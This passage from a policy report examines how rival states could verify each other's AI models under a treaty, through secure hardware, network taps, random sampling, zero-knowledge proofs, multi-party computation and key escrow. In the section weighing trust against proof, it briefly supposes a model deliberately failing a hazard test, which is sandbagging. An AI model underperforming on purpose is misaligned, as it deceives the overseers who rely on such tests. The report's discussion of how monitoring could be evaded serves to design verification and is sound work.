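State B can't rule out tampering by examining the chip it is going to use. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it. Even destructive imaging may miss some sabotage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which left its visible layout untouched. Cankaya calls such changes nearly impossible to detect, even with an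 electron microscope. That may be too pessimistic, because a Japanese team reported in 2014 that it could reveal them with careful microscopy, though doing this for billions of transistors would be much harder.

### Why it matters who owns the building

Research published in 2025 showed that commercial enclaves can leak secrets to someone with physical access to the server, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*.

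The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. AMD acknowledged the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but plans no fix, because its enclaves were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Harack and colleagues had already noted that Nvidia did not design the enclaves on its H100-generation chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

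This position is reasonable for a company selling to cloud customers. A cloud provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, so the enclave mainly has to stop dishonest administrators and hackers. Under the invented clause, however, the guards work for State A. Its engineers can spend months alone with the machine and can practise on identical ones first.

Moving the machine to State B only reverses the problem, because State B's engineers could then try to steal the weights. It would help somewhat if State A controlled the room, as a country controls its embassy abroad. But Harack and colleagues point out that State B, as host, would still decide which people and equipment could reach the site, could monitor signals coming out of it, and could seize it by force if the agreement collapsed.

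### Chips that both sides can check

The two states could try to make the chip trustworthy, or arrange the equipment so that they need to trust the chip less. These are rough assessments of the main options.

| Approach | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open design, with sample chips taken apart | Slower chips, and the loss of the samples | Small security chips exist, but no comparable AI chip |
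| Joint design and manufacture | A shared production line, with trade secrets at risk | Plausible for simple chips |
| Random selection of units | Spare units to take apart | Usable for simple equipment |
| Two machines that must agree | Duplicate hardware and matching software | Common for catching faults, untested between rivals |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | New casings and regular inspections | Mostly proposals |
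| Jointly verified data centre | A building that both sides guard permanently | Construction could start, but security is unsolved |

An open design lets anyone study the plans for a chip. Gloria Z mentions OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, projects that publish designs for security chips, and notes that some open designs are already in products such as Chromebooks. Security chips of this kind are small components that handle keys and check software when a machine starts. State B could learn from published plans what the chip should contain, but it would still have to check that the factory followed them.

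State B could check that the chips match their published design by destroying a sample. A laboratory images the top layer of a chip, strips it away, images the next layer, and compares the pictures with the design. This works best on older, larger circuits, which run more slowly. The chance of catching a cheat depends less on the size of the sample than on how many doctored chips cheating requires. If State A has to doctor a tenth of its chips to gain anything, a modest sample will almost certainly include one. If one doctored chip among 1,000 is enough to steal the hazard questions, State B could destroy 300 chips and still have a 70% chance of missing it.

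Joint manufacture would let both sides watch the chip being made. Harack and colleagues expect companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to strongly resist this for the most advanced chips, because inspectors would see the methods that keep those companies ahead. The two states might manage it with a simple chip made on an older production line, which they could put in networking equipment outside the AI servers, where it doesn't need to be especially fast. Harack and colleagues think equipment like this might take only several months of focused work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to design and reach enough data centres.

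Nuclear arms control gives less reason for confidence. Cankaya argues that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear agreement could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya recommends that AI researchers largely stop trying to develop a mutually trusted processor.

### Choosing one unit at random

Random selection makes it risky to doctor even one machine. State A delivers ten supposedly identical units, and State B picks one at random for the test and takes the other nine apart at home. If State A doctored two or more, State B will take apart at least one of them. If it doctored just one, there is a 90% chance that State B takes that unit apart rather than using it in the test.

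Those odds assume that State B can recognise a doctored unit when it opens one. They also assume that both sides watch and seal the chosen unit, since State A could otherwise swap it on the way to the test. State B can't take that unit home to inspect it afterwards, because the unit will have held State A's weights.

Britain and Norway faced a similar problem in a joint project on warhead dismantlement that began in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not lawfully share information that would help it build one. Their scientists worked together on an information barrier made from fairly simple electronics that both sides could examine. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and a cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

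Joint design and random selection work well together because designing the equipment jointly lets both sides agree on what a unit should contain, and opening randomly chosen units checks that the delivered ones match. But the British and Norwegian equipment only had to recognise a particular kind of radioactive material. A server that runs a trillion-parameter model has far more places to hide something, and State B would struggle to take nine of them apart properly.

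### Two machines that must agree

The states could also each supply a machine instead of sharing one. A device copies the weights and questions to both machines, each machine runs the test, and the result leaves the room only if the two outputs are identical.

State A and State B each trust their own machine. State A's machine can't issue a false pass, because State B's would give a different result. State B's machine can't hide some of the weights in its output, because the output would no longer match State A's. Backdoors in both machines can do little harm unless one side can exploit both at once. Cankaya suggests adding a third machine from another country, and insists that the machines share as little hardware and software as possible, since a flaw shared by all of them would defeat the arrangement. Aircraft and spacecraft already compare the outputs of several computers, although mainly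 to catch faults rather than sabotage.

State B's machine could still leak information through deliberate disagreements. If it gives a wrong answer whenever a certain digit in the weights is 1, State B learns that digit from the missing result. Each failure reveals only about one bit, so the parties could set a limit on failures and investigate any machine that exceeds it.

Machines that haven't been tampered with may also produce different results from the same computation because they round differently. Cankaya proposes recording how the original machine did its arithmetic, including the chip model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests it processed together. Another computer can then imitate the original's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, but describes the software as a proof of concept that still needs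 to be made efficient.

### Sealed cases and shared buildings

A tamper-evident enclosure puts the equipment that has to be trusted around the AI chip instead of inside it. In 2024 James Petrie and others proposed a version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A sealed case holds the AI chip and a simpler processor that both sides can inspect. Data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, so the processor can record what the chip is doing or block work that breaks an agreed rule. The manufacturer can make the AI chip as fast and opaque as it likes, provided the chip has no other way to communicate.

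The case has to show whether anyone has opened it. In one method, sensors read tiny random flaws in the case's material as a fingerprint. Cutting or drilling the case changes the fingerprint, and some proposals would have the hardware disable itself in response. Harack and colleagues apply the same idea to larger enclosures, from one holding several hundred chips to a shipping container holding a data centre. This would let states monitor older AI chips that lack suitable security features.

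A state can buy copies of a protective enclosure and practise opening them. Cankaya doubts that, without guards or cameras, tamper-proofing will withstand a highly capable adversary in the near future, or perhaps ever. If so, enclosures may be most useful for reducing what guards have to watch.

Harack and colleagues go further and propose a neutral data centre that both sides guard. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. They think the best location might be a country not closely aligned with either side, or several such countries so that no single host could threaten to shut the service down. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if it feared an attack.

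A small centre could be cut off completely from outside networks, since it would only have to check samples of other data centres' work. The rivals could also move some of their ordinary AI work into larger shared centres. The material would then never have to leave the building for inspection, and a state that quit the agreement would risk losing the chips it had put there. That risk would discourage cheating, but also make governments reluctant to move their most important computers abroad.

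Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly start at once, but that the main security problems have no publicly known robust solutions. Even a well-guarded private data centre may not withstand the best-resourced intelligence services, and two of those services would have inside access to this one.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Some newer designs require no shared chip on the AI servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both propose recording all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers through its cables. The servers are of little use without this traffic, so a complete record of it gives the verifier something to check. Cankaya's design is also called "Glass Perimeter", because glass fibres carry the data between the two sides'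 equipment.

Its most important part is an optical splitter, in which two or more glass fibres are fused so that light from one continues into the others. It copies a signal without any electronics, and an inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. For the invented clause, the system would work like this:

1. State B installs a tap on the fibre that connects State A's servers to their users. The tap receives a copy of the traffic, cuts it into segments and computes a hash of each. It has one fixed function and cannot be reprogrammed.
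2. The hashes leave through State A's own equipment. State A computes the same hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else, then retransmits them with its own laser and at its own pace. This removes messages hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets State B's tap confirm that State A has not altered the hashes.
3. State A keeps the original traffic, along with a record of which request and reply each segment belongs to.
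4. Days or months later, State B picks some of the hashes at random. State A has to bring the matching traffic into an isolated room in the same building, with the weights and settings that it says it used.
5. Computers from both sides, and preferably a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They run the approved model again and see whether it produces the same replies.
6. If the computers agree, only their short verdict leaves the room.

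The hash of the weights in that room must match the hash on the test certificate. If the officials were using a different model, the approved one would not reproduce their replies. Matching hashes and replies would therefore link the tested model to the deployed one, without State B having to trust an attestation from State A's chips.

The two states can also postpone the difficult part. Because the hashes fix what State A sent, inspectors can re-examine the same traffic once they have better software. Someone cheating in 2026 would therefore have to anticipate what inspectors might be able to detect in 2028.

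Cankaya wants the equipment to be ready in weeks or months and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has built the full system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, whose authors include Cankaya, estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but not against an owner with a government's resources.

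### How many segments to check

State B can re-run a random sample of the segments instead of all of them. Suppose 1% of the segments are false, meaning they don't come from the approved model. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on a genuine segment. The chance that 300 independent checks all land on genuine segments is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

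In general, if a fraction p of the segments is false and State B makes n checks, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Cankaya gives these results:

| Random checks | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Checking a sample of 300 segments works about as well for a billion segments as for a million, so sampling could be practical in a very large data centre.

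A small percentage can still be a lot of cheating. If each of State A's 50,000 officials receives 200 replies a day, and each reply is one segment, the servers produce 10 million segments a day. One per cent of that is 100,000 replies. A weapons team might need only 1,000 a day, or 0.01%. With 300 checks a day, State B would have about a 3% chance of catching the team on any one day and about a 59% chance over a month. To have a 95% chance within a single day, it would need about 30,000 checks.

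State B could improve its odds by checking suspicious traffic more often, but State A supplies the labels describing each segment's contents. State A would label the weapons team's requests as something routine. State B should therefore keep choosing most of its samples at random.

### What could go wrong

The sampling calculation assumes that checking a false segment always reveals that it is false. This is plausible when checking whether a particular model produced a particular reply, but less so when the computers must judge whether a reply helped someone design a weapon, because the screening software may misunderstand the reply or the user may have disguised the request.

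The calculation also assumes that all the traffic goes through the taps. State A might send data out by radio or through the power lines, so the system needs shielding, filters, sensors and people watching who goes in. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden channels below thousands of bits a second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, it would take about 250 years to smuggle out the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits each. But the same channel could carry nearly 2 million words of English a day, more than enough for the weapons team, so the hidden channels would have to be much narrower for the invented clause.

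Besides the model's replies, the fibre carries ordinary network traffic such as file transfers, administrators' commands and other tenants' data. State A could hide replies in any of this traffic that the inspectors cannot reproduce. Cankaya leaves open how much of the outgoing traffic a real data centre could account for.

Training a model is harder to monitor than using it to answer questions, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another during training and little of it has to cross the outer fibre. Under a treaty that capped training, inspectors would have to either draw the perimeter around the whole training cluster or tap its much faster internal links. The invented clause limits only deployment, so its inspectors could start with the outer fibre.

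A check may also fail when nobody has cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, and software can mishandle an unusual request. If State A can explain away every failure as a malfunction, the checks will do little to deter it, but an agreement that treated every bug as a violation wouldn't last long. Cankaya wants the parties to measure, before the agreement starts, how often compliant systems fail the checks, and to decide in advance how to investigate failures.

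Random checks deter State A only if it wants to stay in the agreement and would face serious consequences if caught. They would not stop a government that had already decided to leave and wanted a few more weeks of secret work. No outside team has published an attempt to break a complete system. The paper presents the design as a draft for specialists to check for mistakes.

State A takes its greatest risk in the isolated room, where State B's computers handle State A's weights in readable form. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. The room may need only about three racks, so guarding it is more practical than guarding a whole data centre to the same standard. But every monitored site would need such a room unless State A agreed to send its secrets to a shared one. State A would also probably never let State B's computers leave.

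## Replacing the intermediary with cryptographic proof

State B needs the isolated room because it wants to repeat calculations that use State A's weights. A zero-knowledge proof would make repeating them unnecessary. State A would run the model on its own machines and send State B a file proving that the answers came from the committed weights. State B could check the file on its own computers, with software it wrote itself, and would learn nothing else about the weights. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s, but researchers have only recently produced them for large language models.

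### From a calculation to a proof

A proof for a neural network takes five steps:

1. The developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences and gives every step one correct result.
2. The developer commits to the weights. It treats the list of weights as points on a curve and publishes a short fingerprint of that curve. This prevents a swap, as a hash does, and also lets the developer later prove the curve's height at any one place.
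3. The developer writes the calculation as equations. Most of the work is multiplying and adding, which is easy to express this way. For harder functions, such as exponentials, the equations require each input and output to appear together in a public table.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the equations hold at random places.
5. The verifier checks those places against the commitment.

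By using random numbers, the verifier can check a result with far less work than recomputing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, P and Q, gives a third table, R, and each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and check whether P × (Q × r) equals R × r, which takes 75 million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near 2 billion, a wrong R will pass at most about once in 2 billion tries.

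In a real proof the verifier doesn't have the tables, so a method called sumcheck reduces the claim about whole tables to a claim about single points on the committed curves. Two different curves, each defined by a million numbers, meet at fewer than a million points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) picks the point at random from about 2 × 10³⁷ possibilities, so the chance of picking one where the curves meet is less than 1 in 10³¹. A single wrong multiplication changes the curve almost everywhere, so this check will almost certainly catch it, whereas re-running a sample of State A's traffic can miss a rare false reply.

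The verifier can choose the random places to check during a live exchange. More often, the prover calculates them from a hash of everything in the proof so far, which leaves it no practical way to pick convenient ones. The proof is then a file that anyone can check, even years later.

These steps make the proof convincing but not secret, because every point the prover reveals gives some information about the curve. To hide the weights, the prover mixes random numbers into the curve before committing to it, so the few points it reveals fit any possible set of weights equally well.

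### The sealed questions

Under the invented clause, State A would commit to its weights, receive State B's 1,000 questions and answer key, and prove that the committed model scores no more than 200. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this order. The auditor fixes the scoring rule, the developer commits to the model, and then the auditor reveals the test. The developer can't retrain the model to suit the questions, because the new weights wouldn't match the commitment.

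But State A has now read the questions, which the sealed test was meant to prevent. A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secrets from the verifier, but the prover has to know every input to the calculation.

State B could use each question only once. If it wrote 20,000 questions, it could run 20 tests of 1,000 questions each. This might work for school chemistry, but questions about weapons are expensive to write, and State B would be giving a rival a useful collection of them.

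### Computing on two sets of secrets

Secure multi-party computation lets two or more parties compute a result from their combined private data without seeing each other's data. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

In one common method, each party splits its numbers into random shares. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 100 and State B wants to hide the number 7. It gives State A the random number 62 and keeps 45, since 62 + 45 = 107, which wraps to 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. State A splits its weights in the same way. To add two hidden numbers, each state adds the shares it holds.

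Multiplication is harder. To multiply a hidden number x by a hidden weight w, the states need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. They reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = w − b, which look random, and then use the identity:

xw = ab + ea + db + de

Each state can calculate its share of the right-hand side. Eventually the two states hold shares of the final result, which they combine to learn "pass" or "fail". A third party can supply the random numbers they need without seeing either side's secrets, or the two states can generate them together with slower cryptography.

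*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that multi-party computation adds a lot of overhead to running a language model, much of it from messages between the parties. In 2023 Ye Dong and others ran a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way and needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, 1,000 one-token answers would take about three and a half days, and 1,000 answers of 200 tokens almost two years.

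Even that speed depended on assumptions that rival states might reject. The system used three computers and assumed that all three would follow the instructions and that no two would collude. The third computer would need an owner, which brings back a kind of intermediary. Some protocols need only two parties and allow for cheating, but they are slower. They would also have to check within the calculation that State A had supplied shares of the committed model and not of a weaker one.

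### What proofs cost

Two systems from 2024 suggested that cryptographic proofs for AI are possible but slow. zkLLM, by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,048 tokens. ZkAudit also covered training. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer using ZkAudit first commits to the training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any agreed calculation on the data and weights.

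In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) still estimate that producing a proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Newer systems designed for language models need much less.

| System | Model | What one measurement covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
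| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One run on 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4, 401 billion | One token after each of 24 prompts | 223 s | 18.8 MB per prompt | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A whole reply, 4,096 tokens with the prompt | 92.5 s | 141 MB | No |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | A score on 512 tokens | 42.4 s | 21 MB | Yes |

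Solberg's figures for Sable come from a single graphics card. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, or about 90 times as long as running a compressed version in standard software. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

FlashProve comes from Anthropic, and the figures in the table are Solberg's account of a competing system. Its Llama 4 model uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than the model's size suggests. The zkLLMPoT time is less reliable because Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of the model's parts instead of timing a complete proof.

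Independent measurements are rare. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one in which a model with 0.27 billion parameters reached 89% of the reported speed on an ordinary processor. This result is reassuring, although the model was tiny.

The whole-number version also behaves differently from the original. With Qwen2.5, Solberg found that the two versions preferred different next tokens at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, and that the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 83.2% to 81.8% after conversion. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tried proofs for samples of layers in models of up to 70 billion parameters, also points out that a commitment to the converted model can't show that it behaves like the original. As with a compressed model, State A would have to serve the same version it had tested.

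Proving how a model was trained takes far longer. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, less than a three-thousandth as many as Qwen2.5. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days. zkLLMPoT avoids this problem by proving only how the finished model performs, although its name refers to proofs of training. That would be enough for the invented clause, but not for a treaty that capped training compute or banned certain data.

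If the states will accept weaker evidence, they can use checks that take much less computation. Anchuri and colleagues have the prover commit to every activation in a run. The verifier picks one number in the output, checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check until it reaches the input. The prover's work takes milliseconds. The method should catch a substantially different model, but it may miss a small change to one answer. It also shows the verifier numbers from inside the model, which State A would probably object to.

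### The price of one test

Suppose State A's model is the size of Qwen2.5-32B, and each question with its answer fits within 4,096 tokens. With one Sable proof per question, State A would need about 26 hours on one graphics card, which would cost $64 at the rental price Solberg uses. Running the model without proofs would take about half an hour. The proofs would fill 141 gigabytes, and State B would need a little over five hours to check them on one core.

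Putting four questions in each proof would cut the time to 18 hours and the cost to $44. Most hazard questions are much shorter than 4,096 tokens. If each used 300 tokens and State A could pack them together without waste, the proofs might take two hours, but Solberg did not test this.

If time and cost scale in proportion to model size, testing a model with a trillion parameters would take about 33 days on one card, or eight hours on 100 cards, and cost roughly $2,000. This estimate is rough because larger models may run into memory limits, but a government could easily afford the test even at ten times the cost.

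However, State A couldn't use Sable as it stands, because each proof reveals new pieces of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that someone could recover all of the weights from about 19,000 proofs. At one proof per question, that is about 19 tests of 1,000 questions each. Solberg intends the present system for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights. If the questions were multiple choice and each answer were one token, 1,000 prompts would fill 42 batches and take about 2.6 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. *Maverick* (2026), which presents another way to check a server's work, puts FlashProve's checking time at about 21 seconds per answer, or nearly six hours for the test. State A would also need a small extra proof to count the correct answers, since State B would otherwise see all 1,000 answers.

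A test limited to one-token answers would miss some of what a model can do when it reasons in writing first. FlashProve can check every token of a longer reply, but to a looser standard. In all these cases State A reads the questions, which is a bigger obstacle to using proofs for the sealed test than money.

### A warhead check with no secret measurement

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method, similar to a zero-knowledge proof, for showing that two nuclear warheads are the same without recording what either looks like inside.

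An information barrier measures the secret and then hides the reading, whereas the 2014 method never produces a secret reading. The inspector sends neutrons through a warhead towards a grid of detectors, which would normally produce a kind of X-ray picture. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring its expected total to the same number, such as 10,000. A detector expected to receive 3,000 neutrons starts at 7,000, and one expected to receive 4,000 starts at 6,000. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 10,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture. If someone has removed material, more neutrons get through and part of the warhead's shape appears.

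The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares identical sets of detectors for a reference warhead and the one under test, and the inspector decides at random which set is used on which warhead. A set prepared for a fake has an even chance of being used on the real reference warhead, where the mismatch would show. After ten rounds, a host that cheated every time would have less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection. The proposed detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they have no electronics to sabotage.

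Glaser, Goldston and others tested the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. The method can show that an object matches a reference warhead, but not what the reference is, so both sides must still accept the reference as real. The inspector could pick it at random from a deployed missile.

### Trust or proof

People who favour proofs distrust the alternatives because governments can bribe or threaten examiners, and a chip's owner may extract its key. A proof doesn't depend on examiners or on a chip's key. Solberg argues that a cryptographic proof is the only way to check a model's output that relies on cryptographic assumptions alone and lets anyone check it later without the weights. For rival states, the most attractive feature may be that each can write its own checking software and run it at home.

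These proofs assume that certain problems are too hard to solve, such as finding two files with the same hash. Those assumptions have held up well, but some are safer than others. zkLLM and zkLLMPoT also rely on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so anyone who had one could forge proofs. Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes, which should withstand such a machine much better.

Mistakes are a more immediate danger. In 2018 a cryptographer working on Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs, found a flaw in a published proof system that would have let someone create unlimited coins. Other experts had missed it for years. The developers fixed it and found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but the secrecy of the proofs made it hard to be sure. FlashProve's designers have used a computer to check the mathematics of their protocol, but they have only tested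 the program that implements it.

Those who favour intermediaries object instead that a proof covers only questions someone has already written as calculations. Suppose a model writes, "I should get this one wrong," while answering a test question. A human examiner would stop the test and investigate, but the proof would cover only the score, with that answer correctly counted as wrong.

Like an audit, a proof about one model also can't rule out the existence of a second model. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, point out that whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents. Baker and colleagues expect measures of this kind to need relatively little preparation.

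Cryptographic proofs are a better choice than a trusted intermediary for verifying a fixed calculation on data the prover already holds, for example to check whether a committed model wrote a particular reply. They do not help much with a model that State A has hidden or trained to fail, which is probably how a determined government would cheat.

### Combining the methods

The table compares the main ways to check State A's model, with costs for the 1,000-question test or its nearest equivalent.

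| Method | What the states must trust | What may leak | Cost | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | The examiners' honesty and discretion | Anything they see and remember | Salaries and long access | Broad ones, including safety practice |
| Enclave | The chip, its maker and its guards | The agreed answer, or everything if the chip fails | Little more than running the test | Any agreed program, using both sides' secrets |
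| Re-running | Machines from both sides and the room they share | The verdict, plus whatever escapes from the room | A second run, plus the room | Whether a declared calculation took place |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hard mathematical problems and correct software | The agreed answer to the verifier, and the questions to the prover | Tens of times a normal run | Fixed calculations on the prover's own data |
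| Multi-party computation | The same, and in faster versions that parties don't collude or cheat | The agreed answer | Days to years, even for a small model | Fixed calculations on both sides' secrets |

For the invented clause, the states could run the sealed test in an enclave and use proofs to check that nobody had forged the result. The enclave would sign the certificate and commit to each of the 1,000 answers. State B would then pick 150 questions at random and reveal them, and State A would have to prove that its committed model gives the answers on record. If State A had broken the enclave and changed 20 answers to bring a score of 220 down to 200, the 150 questions would have about a 96% chance of including at least one changed answer. At Sable's speed, the 150 proofs would take about four hours. After each test, State B would have to replace only the 150 revealed questions instead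 of all 1,000.

Proofs could also replace the isolated room for checking the model in daily use. State B's network tap would still record hashes of the traffic, and State B would still choose 300 segments at random. State A would then prove that the approved model produced each reply, without revealing the weights or its officials' questions to State B. State A, as the prover, already has those questions, so they don't need to be hidden from it. If each segment needed a proof the size of Sable's, a day's sample would take one graphics card about eight hours. However, State A would need a version that hides the weights.

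## Holding weights or keys for conditional release

A proof can show State B that State A's model failed the hazard test, but it can't stop State A from deploying the model anyway. A treaty could require State A to put something it needs or values in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it only under stated conditions. The deposit might be the model's weights, the key that decrypts them, money or a building full of chips.

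Escrow can serve three purposes, and a deposit that suits one may be useless for another:

- Evidence: the holder keeps a copy of the weights, logs or training data, which arbitrators can examine if the states later disagree about what State A did.
- Compensation: the holder keeps something valuable that State A forfeits if it breaks the agreement, and State B may receive it.
- Prevention: the holder keeps something State A needs to run the model, and releases it only after the model passes the test.

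A copy of the weights is good evidence. A hash would show whether State A had altered a file, but couldn't replace a file that State A claimed to have deleted. The agency in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty could collect such evidence from the checkpoints it may request, but *Article IV* does not require governments to give up their own copies.

For the same reason, depositing a copy of the weights would not prevent State A from deploying the model. A deposit of physical material, by contrast, does prevent the owner from using it. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reported in 2026 that Kazakhstan was a possible custodian for Iran's uranium under an agreement with Washington, and Iran could not enrich uranium stored there.

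A copy is also poor compensation. State B would gain a model that might be out of date by then, and State A would lose only its exclusive use of that model.

### Keeping a usable copy from the developer

To prevent deployment, the treaty has to ensure that State A either never holds a readable copy of the weights or doesn't control the chips it would run them on.

The first is difficult because the developer's engineers can normally read every checkpoint during training. If they encrypted the finished weights and gave away the key, State B would have to take their word that no readable copy remained, since nobody can inspect every drive in a country. The encryption would have to be in place before training began. Sealed training machines would encrypt each checkpoint before writing it out, using a key that State A had never seen. This might be possible in a data centre that both states guarded,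 but no rival states have built one.

Once the model passed, the key would go to the machines that serve the model, not to State A's engineers. Each machine would first attest that it was running the approved program. If the engineers later broke into one machine and copied the readable weights, withdrawing the key would never stop them from using that copy.

A lock on the chips is easier to restore. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that runs only with a valid licence, where the risks to each state depend on who issues the licences. If State A issues its own under State B's observation, it can leave the agreement with its chips still working. If State B issues them, State A may lose the use of its chips when it leaves, but State B could also withhold licences to win an unrelated dispute. Each state could control the other's licences, which Harack and colleagues compare to the mutual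 vulnerability of nuclear deterrence. The states could also divide the power to issue licences among several parties.

Governments are wary of locks that a rival might control. Harack and colleagues recall that the United States once considered sharing technology with Pakistan to help secure its nuclear arsenal. Pakistan worried that the technology might let the United States stop it from using its own weapons, and no method available at the time could resolve this concern. State A would have the same worry about a model that its army relied on.

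### Checking the deposit and splitting the key

Well-encrypted weights look like random numbers, so State A could deposit a worthless file and nobody would notice until it was needed. The holders should therefore rehearse a release. They would send what they hold to a sealed computer, which would decrypt the file, compare its hash with the one on the test certificate, run the model on a few public questions, and then wipe its own memory. The computer would report only whether the deposit was genuine.

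A single holder of the key would be a very tempting target for bribery. Threshold secret sharing divides the key among several holders so that at least a set number of them must cooperate to rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Pick two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and use them to draw the curve 7 + 3x + 2x². The holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The first three would calculate:

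3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two holders can't recover the secret, because every possible secret fits some curve through both of their points. Real systems use much larger numbers, which wrap around at a prime so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

Whoever draws the curve knows the secret, so the deposit would not prevent anything if State A drew it. The holders would instead have to generate the key together, using a protocol in which none of them sees the whole key.

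Now suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving up its share too early, whether because of a bribe, a hack or an order from its government, and that these chances are independent. The key gets out early if at least three of the five fail:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the key is also about 0.9%, because three losses leave only two shares, too few to recover the key.

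| Shares needed | Chance of early release | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five shares makes early release almost impossible, but it also makes losing the key quite likely. Harack and colleagues point out that the rule also gives every holder a veto, and that destroying any one of the five sites would block all future releases.

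ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, uses a similar arrangement to protect the key that secures them. At each of two sites in the United States, at least three of seven trusted volunteers have to attend before staff can use the key. In February 2020 the volunteers attended, but the lock on a safe failed, which delayed use of the key for several days until a locksmith came.

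The 0.9% figure depends on the holders failing independently. Suppose three of the five answer to the same government, which has a 10% chance of ordering them to hand over their shares. That order would release the key, and without it the other two holders have too few shares to do so. The chance of early release is therefore back to 10%, the same as with one holder. If only two holders share a loyalty, the chance still rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. Three holders who use the same model of safe have a similar problem if someone finds a flaw in it.

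### How the Clipper chip failed

The American government tried splitting keys between two offices in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators listen in. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to hold half of each chip's key, and an office in the Treasury Department the other half. An agency that wanted to listen had to certify that it had legal authority for the wiretap and give the chip's identification number. Both offices would then release their halves.

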